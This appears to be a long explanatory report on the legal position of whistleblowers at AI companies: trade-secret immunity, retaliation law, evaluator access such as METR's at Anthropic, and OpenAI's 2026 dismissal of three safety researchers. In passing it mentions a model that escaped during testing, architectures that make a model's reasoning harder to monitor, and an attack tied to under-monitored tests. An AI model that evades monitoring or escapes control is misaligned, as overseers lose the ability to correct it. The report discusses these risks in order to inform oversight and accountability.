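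AIWI has since invited employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to take an anonymous survey about what might stop them from speaking up and which channels they would use. It developed the survey with Coventry University and plans to turn the results into a report. AIWI promises participants that it will collect no metadata, but it also says it monitors metadata about how people complete the survey to catch impostors.

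AIWI also reviewed six cases of whistleblowers who gave their names. In each case, it found that the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that the company made some change. Cases become well known partly because they had an effect, so these six cannot show how often a typical internal report succeeds.

Reporting internally can also lead to retaliation. AIWI cites figures that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. This doesn't show how often internal reports lead to retaliation, or even that reporting externally is safer. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a confidential SEC report it never learns about.

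### What Anthropic's staff may tell METR

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own.

The arrangement also changes what Anthropic's staff may say. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said employees should share information with METR except for certain categories. These include model architectures, the internal designs of its models, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data and legally privileged information are also off limits.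 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, the dangers of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

An Anthropic employee can therefore show METR a worrying test result without breaking the non-disclosure agreement, but the excluded categories could still limit what the employee can share. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had raised concerns about new architectures that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same concern could probably tell METR that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models, but might not be allowed to describe the design that caused it.

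METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval, so a danger that an employee reveals to METR could eventually become public. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. METR's staff must also follow strict confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns them about risks as small as a revealing calendar entry and asks them to avoid sweeping public statements about what a developer's models can do.

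Anthropic's permission has limits that an employee could easily miss. It applies only to the METR team working with the company, and other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. The permission does not make METR a protected recipient under Californian law, so an employee who wants statutory protection should also tell a manager or the attorney general.

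If the example tester's company adopted Anthropic's rules, the tester could ask METR whether the omitted test was sound. The tester would be safest asking on the company's own systems. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, says OpenAI accused him of talking to an outsider through unsanctioned channels. He says former colleagues have become afraid to talk to third parties at all, and he now wants AI companies to set clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors.

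## Trade secrets: immunity, lawsuits and prosecution

Trade-secret law can apply to an insider who never signed a non-disclosure agreement, because employees usually owe their employer a duty of confidentiality. Misusing a trade secret can also have heavier consequences than breaking a contract, since a company can win extra damages if the misuse was deliberate, and some misuse is a crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue in federal court and gave whistleblowers immunity for some confidential disclosures.

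### What makes information a trade secret

Almost any technical, business or financial information can be a trade secret under the definition in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, divides the test into three parts. The information must actually be secret, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the secrecy must give it economic value. Facts that an employee has memorised can qualify, so leaving documents at the office does not remove the risk.

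The third part helps whistleblowers most. The information has to be valuable because someone who could profit from it, such as a rival developer, doesn't know it. A company may lose customers when a scandal becomes public, but that loss alone probably doesn't make the scandal a trade secret.

The table applies the test to four things an AI employee might disclose. The answers are inferences from the statute's wording.

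| Item | Probably a trade secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes, unless the company has published them | A rival could run the model without paying to train it |
| The model's architecture | Yes, apart from any published details | A rival could copy the design |
| A dangerous test result | Doubtful for the finding itself, more likely for the test method | A rival gains little from learning that a model escaped, but could reuse the test or avoid a failed training technique |
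| An email showing that managers ignored a warning | Usually not | Its secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation, though technical details in it may qualify |

An employee who reports the finding but not the method therefore takes less risk. The email may still be confidential under a contract, or privileged if it asks a lawyer for advice.

A developer can also lose trade secret protection through carelessness. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a January 2026 case in which a woman claimed OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public AI tool. The court dismissed her claim because she had shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. By the same reasoning, a developer that sent a test result to outside partners without confidentiality terms would struggle to call it a trade secret.

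### The whistleblower immunity

Section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code removes both civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law for certain disclosures. The U.S. Code sets these conditions for a disclosure outside court:

1. The employee makes it in confidence. Posting the same document online would not qualify, even if officials read it there.
2. The recipient is a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. The employee may reach the official "directly or indirectly".
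3. The sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Because the last condition includes the word "solely", an employee who also used the documents to bargain for a larger severance payment might lose the immunity. The provision doesn't say that the suspicion must be reasonable, but an employee with an absurd suspicion would struggle to convince a court that reporting was the real purpose.

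The employee doesn't need to have already hired the lawyer. The immunity covers investigating as well as reporting, so an employee can show a lawyer the evidence and ask whether it reveals a violation. A public chatbot is no substitute for a lawyer. Mondaq also reports that in *United States v. Heppner* a judge ruled that documents a defendant had made with a public AI tool were not privileged, even though he later gave them to his lawyer.

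The immunity also covers a trade secret in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. Under the U.S. Code, the filing need not concern a suspected violation or be made solely to report one, but the employee needs a case in which to file it. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the trade secret to their lawyer and use it in court, if they file any document containing it under seal and don't otherwise disclose it without a court order.

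In contracts that govern confidential information, employers must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting violations. An employer can still sue an employee who received no such notice, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees.

The immunity does not by itself prevent a claim for breach of contract. To block such a claim, the employee needs another rule, such as SB 53's ban on enforcing contracts against protected disclosures.

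### Lawful dangers, evaluators and journalists

Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law doesn't meet the first three conditions, because there is no suspected violation to report. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a lawful catastrophic risk, but if the report contained a trade secret, the developer could still try to sue under the federal act, which state law can't override. Employees in New York and Illinois who report lawful dangers could face the same problem.

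The employee would have good arguments against the lawsuit. It might itself be illegal retaliation, and a confidential report to an official rarely causes a company any loss. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every protected disclosure. If Congress adopted this, the employee would not have to make those arguments.

If the example tester confidentially reports the omission to the attorney general as a breach of SB 53, the federal immunity would cover the report, because it concerns a suspected violation of law.

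Telling METR is riskier, because an evaluator isn't an official and isn't acting as an attorney. The tester could argue that METR was an indirect route to an official, but the statute doesn't define "indirectly". Relying on permission of the kind Anthropic has given its staff is much safer, because disclosing a trade secret is misappropriation only if the owner hasn't consented.

Officials of foreign governments and the EU are also not on the list, so an employee in California who sends a trade secret to the EU's AI Office cannot rely on the immunity.

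The immunity also does not cover disclosures to journalists. Wilson and colleagues conclude that sharing trade secrets with the media or the public remains illegal. However, an employee can give a journalist a finding that is not a trade secret without breaching this law.

### Taking documents

A lawful disclosure doesn't excuse obtaining the evidence unlawfully. The statute grants immunity for "disclosure" and expressly does not authorise acts such as "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". Courts therefore ask separately what the employee took and how.

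Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurance company Unum, carried boxes of documents out of its offices in 2016 and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued, he claimed the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report violations. The judge also ordered him to hand over the documents. An employee who qualifies for the immunity may therefore still have to defend a lawsuit to prove it.

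Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego internet bank BofI, had more success. He copied records before reporting suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators, and BofI sued him for taking confidential information. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2017), a federal judge let him argue that whistleblower protection justified the copying. He said that the records related to his allegations and that he feared the bank would destroy evidence. A jury later ordered BofI to pay him damages.

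Neither ruling gives employees a general right to copy files. An employee who can link each document to a specific allegation has a stronger defence than one who takes whole boxes of documents or copies gigabytes of files, as Mary Cafasso did.

It also matters whether the employee was allowed to open the files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break the main federal hacking law by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though his reason was improper. A tester who opens logs available to their own account is in a similar position. Using a colleague's password to open them could be a crime, even if the logs reveal a serious danger.

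An employee can be dismissed for accessing information even if the access wasn't a crime. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says the company cited her access to an executive's email, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting and that she later opened a confidential message by accident.

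### What a company can win in a lawsuit

A court can order an employee to keep a trade secret confidential or to take steps to protect it. The U.S. Code also allows damages for the owner's actual loss and for any further profit the employee made from the secret. Instead of those damages, the court can set a reasonable royalty, which is the price of a licence to use the secret.

If the employee acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice those damages and make the employee pay the company's legal fees. A $1 million loss could cost the employee $3 million before fees. The company must sue within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation.

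In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order property seized to stop a trade secret from spreading, without first hearing from the person it is taken from. An employee could lose a laptop this way before learning of the lawsuit. The U.S. Code requires the company to support its request with sworn evidence.

These remedies are a much greater threat to someone who publishes a model's architecture than to someone who reports a dangerous result. The company would have to show that misuse of a trade secret caused its loss, and losing customers because they learned that a model is unsafe is a different kind of loss. An employee can recover legal fees if the company brought its claim in bad faith, though bad faith is difficult to prove.

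### Theft and economic espionage

The two federal crimes differ mainly in whom the defendant meant to benefit. Both cover unauthorised copying as well as ordinary theft, along with attempts and conspiracies.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The defendant intends the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent connected to one |
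| Harm to the owner | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner | Not required |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count for an individual | Normally $250,000 | $5 million |

Section 1832 is a poor fit for most whistleblowing because of its economic benefit requirement. An employee who warns a newspaper about a dangerous model and receives nothing in return usually doesn't intend to enrich anyone. Prosecutors would have a better argument if the employee sold the documents or passed them to an investor betting against the company's shares.

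The espionage offence doesn't require the benefit to be economic. Its wording could conceivably cover an employee who gave an unpublished model design to a foreign regulator, although that is far from the spying Congress was trying to stop. Moving abroad would not necessarily help, because both offences can apply to conduct overseas if the defendant is an American citizen or permanent resident, or did something in the United States to further the crime. Whether another country would extradite the person is a separate question.

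### What prosecutors proved against Linwei Ding

Ding's case shows what the government has to prove. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

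Ding's lawyer told the jury that he "never used" the files and never transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence also argued that the files were not trade secrets. The jury convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Copying a trade secret with the required intent is enough for a conviction, even if the defendant never shares it.

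On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but kept those for theft, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's finding that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after the copying.

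*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that this was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the theft. The sentence also included two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in payments.

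Other defendants have received much longer sentences. The Department of Justice says Chenguang Gong was sentenced to 46 months for one count of trade-secret theft, after transferring files on technology for detecting missiles.

Ding was appealing his conviction in October, when the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

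His purpose was different from a whistleblower's. The evidence concerned a plan to profit from Google's technology, not an attempt to warn anyone about a danger. But a whistleblower who uploads test logs to a personal account leaves much the same electronic trail. If that person joins a rival soon afterwards, prosecutors or the old employer could cite the new job as evidence of a commercial motive. Giving the logs promptly to a lawyer or the attorney general would be evidence against such a motive.

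### Lawsuits over safety leaks

No AI developer appears to have sued anyone for leaking safety information or publicly referred anyone to prosecutors for it. Companies may have taken such action without the public knowing, since arbitration is private and they don't have to announce referrals.

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets. OpenAI, for example, has accused a former employee of taking more than 100 confidential hardware files to Apple, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*. Apple says it has found no evidence for the claim.

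OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed is the closest recent case involving safety staff. The company's public statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, did not mention a lawsuit or a referral. The researchers deny any part in a leak to *The Information*, a technology news site, about the architectures of OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI could much more easily defend those architectures as trade secrets than a finding that a model was unsafe.

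A developer may hesitate to sue over a safety leak because the case would draw attention to the danger and could force the company to produce more documents about it. An insider can't count on that restraint, because it is a business decision.

### Protection of journalists' sources

The law protects journalists who publish leaked information much better than it protects the people who leak it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host was not liable for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern because he had played no part in the recording, a defence that was not available to the person who made it.

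Shield laws let journalists refuse to identify their sources, and California's is among the strongest. A state appeals court applied it in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), after Apple tried to find out who had given two websites details of an unreleased music device. The court refused to make the sites reveal their sources, even though Apple said the details were trade secrets. It also blocked Apple from getting one site's messages from the site's email provider.

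Federal protection for reporters' sources is weaker, which matters because a company can bring a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act in federal court. Congress has not passed a shield law, but many federal courts let journalists protect sources in civil cases. A company may overcome this protection by showing that it needs the name and cannot get it elsewhere. In criminal cases, the Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury, the body that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. The reporter Judith Miller spent 85 days in jail in 2005 before testifying about a source. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew internal rules that had sharply limited its demands for reporters' records.

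Even if a journalist never reveals a source's name, the company may identify the source from its own records. It can see who opened a file, printed it or sent it to a personal account, and it can dismiss the person it identifies. A shield law gives the source no defence against that dismissal or a lawsuit.

A source can sue a newspaper that breaks a promise of confidentiality, but the harm may come long before a court rules. Dan Cohen, who worked in advertising, gave reporters damaging records about a political candidate in 1982 after they promised not to name him. Two newspapers named him anyway, and his employer dismissed him the same day. The Supreme Court allowed his claim against the newspapers nine years later, in *Cohen v. Cowles Media*.

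## Retaliation: how it happens and how it is proved

An employee who loses a job after making a protected disclosure has to show that the disclosure helped cause the dismissal. Employers rarely admit this. They usually give another reason, such as poor work or a broken rule, which may be genuine, invented, or only part of the explanation.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must prove four things, each on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not:

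1. they made a protected disclosure;
2. the employer knew or suspected that they had made it;
3. they suffered harm at work, such as dismissal or demotion;
4. the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision.

The employer must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. It needs clear and convincing evidence, a standard well above "more likely than not" but below what a criminal conviction requires. SB 53 and section 1102.5 divide the burdens the same way.

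Suppose a tester misses several deadlines, reports a danger and is then dismissed. An email shows that the manager was willing to overlook the deadlines until the report arrived. The report contributed to the dismissal, even if the missed deadlines mattered more. The company could still win by showing that it had always dismissed people with the same record.

### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage investments for the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor had recently given him a strong performance review but eventually recommended removing him. UBS dismissed Murray about a month after his second complaint, and a jury later awarded him $903,300.

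In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a whistleblower need not show that the employer felt any hostility. The decision reversed an appeals court, which had thrown out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". A company that dismisses someone without hostility, to keep a client happy, has still treated that person worse because of the disclosure. UBS objected that employers would become liable for innocent decisions, but the justices answered that employers can defend themselves by proving they would have done the same without the disclosure.

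Murray lost his award again a year later. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals ruled two to one that this was too loose, because the whistleblowing must actually help cause the dismissal. The court gave the example of a company that asks a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing affected how the company carried out the dismissal, but it may not have been a reason for it.

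The ruling also spared UBS from paying $1.77 million in legal bills (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). That left Murray facing a new trial more than 13 years after he lost his job.

The 2025 ruling binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Several other appeals courts have used the looser wording, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. An Anthropic employee who sues in San Francisco may find retaliation easier to prove than one who sues in Manhattan. The advantage is uncertain because, as the Second Circuit Court of Appeals noted, none of those other cases had decided whether the wording was suitable for a jury.

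### Evidence of a hidden reason

Few managers write down that they dismissed someone for whistleblowing, so courts rely heavily on circumstantial evidence. A dismissal soon after a disclosure suggests a connection. The employee's case is also stronger if colleagues who broke the same rule kept their jobs, the company skipped its usual warnings, or its explanation changed over time.

Under section 98.6 of California's Labor Code, an employer who punishes someone within 90 days of protected conduct is presumed to have retaliated. Protected conduct includes disclosures that section 1102.5 protects. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason for the punishment.

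Employees who report anonymously may find it harder to win a case, because the company can deny knowing who made the report. Section 1102.5 partly solves this because it also protects suspected whistleblowers. An employee who sends a manager a dated email gives up anonymity, but the email proves what the employee reported and that the company knew.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

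This test is difficult to apply to the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026, because the company has not said publicly what they did. Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni tested models for unintended goals and also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

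On 1 September, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI announced a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

*The Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the attack. Security officers found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to *The Information*.

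California generally forbids employers from asking for an employee's personal messages, except when the employer reasonably believes they are relevant to a misconduct investigation. The requests to see the phones were therefore not necessarily illegal.

In an open letter published on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't monitor. They also said that Korbak had followed policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They wrote that Wang had asked for her access to the executive's inbox to end, that the IT department had failed to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening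 the sensitive email.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak also says that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and without details.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced by Financial Express. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the researchers that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

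| Subject | What both sides accept | What they dispute | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak inquiry | OpenAI questioned the three researchers about a suspected leak | Whether they shared confidential information with outsiders | Who gave *The Information* its story |
| Signal | Some of them used disappearing messages with Greenblatt | Whether this was misconduct or normal security practice | What the deleted messages contained |
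| METR | OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR | Whether he broke the rules for doing so | Which conversation broke which rule |
| The executive's email | Wang's access was not itself the problem | Whether she misused it or opened one message by accident | How many messages she opened |
| The reason for dismissal | OpenAI cited a loss of trust | Whether their safety concerns contributed | What the further breach of trust was |

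The researchers could easily show that they lost their jobs and that managers knew about their concerns. It would be harder to prove that the concerns helped cause the dismissals. Balesni was circulating a proposal against opaque model designs in August, weeks before the inquiry. But the leak story came out in between, and it fits the company's account just as well. OpenAI appears to have kept nearly all the employees who signed July's petition for a slowdown, which suggests that public dissent alone did not get people dismissed. However, the three researchers were more prominent than most signatories and more closely involved with outside evaluators.

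How OpenAI treated the researchers' colleagues could be decisive. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If investigators found the same setting on other employees' phones and took no action, OpenAI would have to explain why it treated the researchers differently. The company says that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The deleted messages might have shown whether anyone shared a secret, so their loss could hurt the researchers as much as the company.

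OpenAI's refusal to give details is weak evidence either way. Companies often keep personnel matters private, and a public accusation could lead to a defamation claim. In a lawsuit, OpenAI would have to state its reason, but it would have to prove that reason by clear and convincing evidence only if the researchers first showed that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal.

### Which of their acts SB 53 would cover

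All three were probably covered employees, since their jobs involved assessing or managing the risk of losing control of a model. The table applies SB 53 to their public accounts of what they did. Its answers are inferences, because no court has yet interpreted these clauses.

| Act | Who received it | Would SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models | People inside OpenAI | Plausibly, if he told a manager and linked the problem to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act |
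| Korbak's concern that METR would get too little access | People inside OpenAI | Doubtful, because limited access to an investigation is not itself a danger |
| Balesni's proposal against opaque designs | Colleagues, a board member and a senior executive | Possibly, but a proposal for the whole industry may not report a specific danger at OpenAI |
| Korbak's and Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt | An outside researcher | No |
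| Wang's signature on the July petition | The public and the US government | Probably not, because a general call to slow down does not report a specific danger |
| Wang's report that she had opened a sensitive email | The executive | No, because it did not concern a danger or a breach of the act |
| The open letter | OpenAI's safety committees and the public | Irrelevant to the dismissals, which came first |

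Their strongest claim under SB 53 would therefore rest on what they told managers, but the company's known objections are mostly to what they told outsiders. Boeing's auditors lost their case because of the same mismatch. To avoid losing the same way, the researchers would have to show that their internal warnings also influenced the decision.

Wang's signature on the petition might have some protection under a different law, which forbids California employers to use the threat of dismissal to control their employees' political activity. According to thezvi, a widely read AI blog, Wang described the petition as asking the US government to pace AI development, so signing it could count as political activity. She would still have to prove that OpenAI dismissed her for signing it.

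Two OpenAI employees gave a warning that fits SB 53 better. Months before the Hugging Face attack, they told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the warning, which a letter from members of Congress attributes to *The New York Times*. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The warning concerned a particular failure and went to people who could correct it. But the employees would still have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe or suspect a breach of the act, and the attack fell far short of 50 deaths.

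### Claims and inquiries since October

None of the three researchers appears to have filed a retaliation claim or reached a settlement by early December 2026. They could have done either privately, and they still have time to file, since California law generally allows three years for such claims.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They gave him until 13 November to reply, but no reply appears to be public. The letter's lead author, Greg Casar, is not neutral. As soon as the news broke, before the researchers had published their account, he accused OpenAI of firing whistleblowers (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). Casar and his colleagues could not force OpenAI to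 answer while in the minority, but House committees under Democratic control could issue subpoenas from January.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not retaliation, so it would not get anyone's job back.

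The lawsuit may still help future whistleblowers. It alleges that testing dangerous models without enough monitoring violates existing Californian law. An employee who reports similar conduct can now argue more easily that they had reasonable cause to suspect a breach, as section 1102.5 requires. Staff outside the safety teams could make the same argument. The argument would weaken if a court rejected the attorney general's theory.

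The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it has not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators in November. But the agreements may limit how evaluators can use warnings from staff. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, another of the four, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

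### Aschenbrenner, the safety executive and Coxon

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

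He also said that he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security at the company, and that OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of just warning him. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, he had the kind of direct evidence that whistleblowers almost never get. But he might still have lost a retaliation claim, because in 2024 no law clearly protected a warning about poor security that did not allege a breach of the law. Grassley's bill would probably cover such a warning as a report of an AI security vulnerability.

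The OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026 had a different dispute with the company, over an accusation of sexual discrimination against her, which she denies. A court would examine when the complaint arose, who investigated it, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others over similar complaints. SB 53 probably would not cover her concerns about child safety, because they did not involve the kinds of catastrophe the act lists. Section 1102.5 might cover them if she told a manager that the product launch she opposed would break a law protecting children.

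Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned publicly that some AI researchers see a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Someone who resigns can usually sue for retaliation only if the employer made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt forced to leave. Coxon does not appear to have alleged this, so he probably has no retaliation claim.

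Resigning let him speak without risking dismissal, and a warning about researchers' opinions need not reveal any trade secret. But he gave up his access to the company's systems and his chance to change its decisions from inside. Daniel Kokotajlo made the same choice at OpenAI in 2024, which also put his equity at risk.

### How whistleblowers fare

Few employees win retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 official decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage, which OSHA decides, and 6.5% of cases before administrative judges.

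Many of them lost before anyone considered why the company had dismissed them. Officials found that the statute did not cover the employer or the type of disclosure, or that the employee had missed the deadline, which was then only 90 days. Moberly also found that officials sometimes applied the burden of proof too harshly to employees. AI staff could lose for similar reasons, because their reports often concern something no statute covers.

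The law has improved since his study. Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 2010, and *Murray* removed any need to prove hostility. Even so, OSHA has continued to rule for the employee in only a small percentage of Sarbanes-Oxley cases, according to its annual figures.

These rates exaggerate how often whistleblowers leave with nothing. Settlements are much more common than official findings of retaliation, and employers have most reason to settle the strongest claims. Some of the claims that fail are weak. The 3.6% success rate therefore does not measure the chances of a tester with good evidence.

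*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This figure probably overstates the average risk, because employees who suffer retaliation are more likely to become known by suing or talking to the press.

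Surveys of ordinary workers avoid that problem, but their results depend on what respondents count as retaliation. In 2020, 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct told the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, that they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% three years earlier. Employers are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so some of the rise may reflect how the survey asked the question or who answered it.

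None of these studies concerns AI companies. AI researchers often have savings and rare skills, so they may recover from dismissal more easily than an accountant would. But they may also have more unvested equity to lose and fewer places to do similar work, since only a few companies train frontier models.

### Losing a visa

A foreign employee can lose the right to stay in the United States long before a retaliation case ends. Workers with an H-1B, the main visa for skilled professionals, normally have up to 60 days after their employment ends to find another sponsor, apply for a different immigration status or leave. They have less time if their permission to stay expires sooner. The deadline for filing a Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaint is longer, at 180 days.

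A new employer can sponsor the worker, who may usually start the new job once the government receives the petition. This works well for someone other companies want to hire quickly, but it is riskier if the worker's dismissal is in the news and their former employer says they mishandled secrets.

The 60 days usually run from the last day for which the company pays wages, so in settlement talks a later end date may be worth more to a foreign employee than extra severance. People whose employer's green card petition has been approved, but who are still waiting for the card, may also be able to request a temporary work permit in compelling circumstances. Official guidance has listed employer retaliation as an example of such circumstances, but immigration officials can refuse the request.

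Federal law specifically protects H-1B workers who report that their employer broke the rules of the visa programme, for instance by underpaying them. This protection does not cover reports about dangerous AI. The example tester would therefore need an immigration lawyer as well as an employment lawyer, preferably before disclosing anything. If the tester had to leave the country, they could continue the lawsuit from abroad, but they would probably need a new visa to return to the old job after winning.

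Temporary relief under SB 53 might let the tester keep the job in the meantime. The tester would have to ask for it almost immediately, and judges are often reluctant to order a company to take back someone it says it can't trust.

### Blacklisting

Blacklisting means refusing to hire someone because of an earlier disclosure. In a 1999 survey of American whistleblowers by the sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, nearly two-thirds said they had been blacklisted, though their answers can't establish why each employer turned them down.

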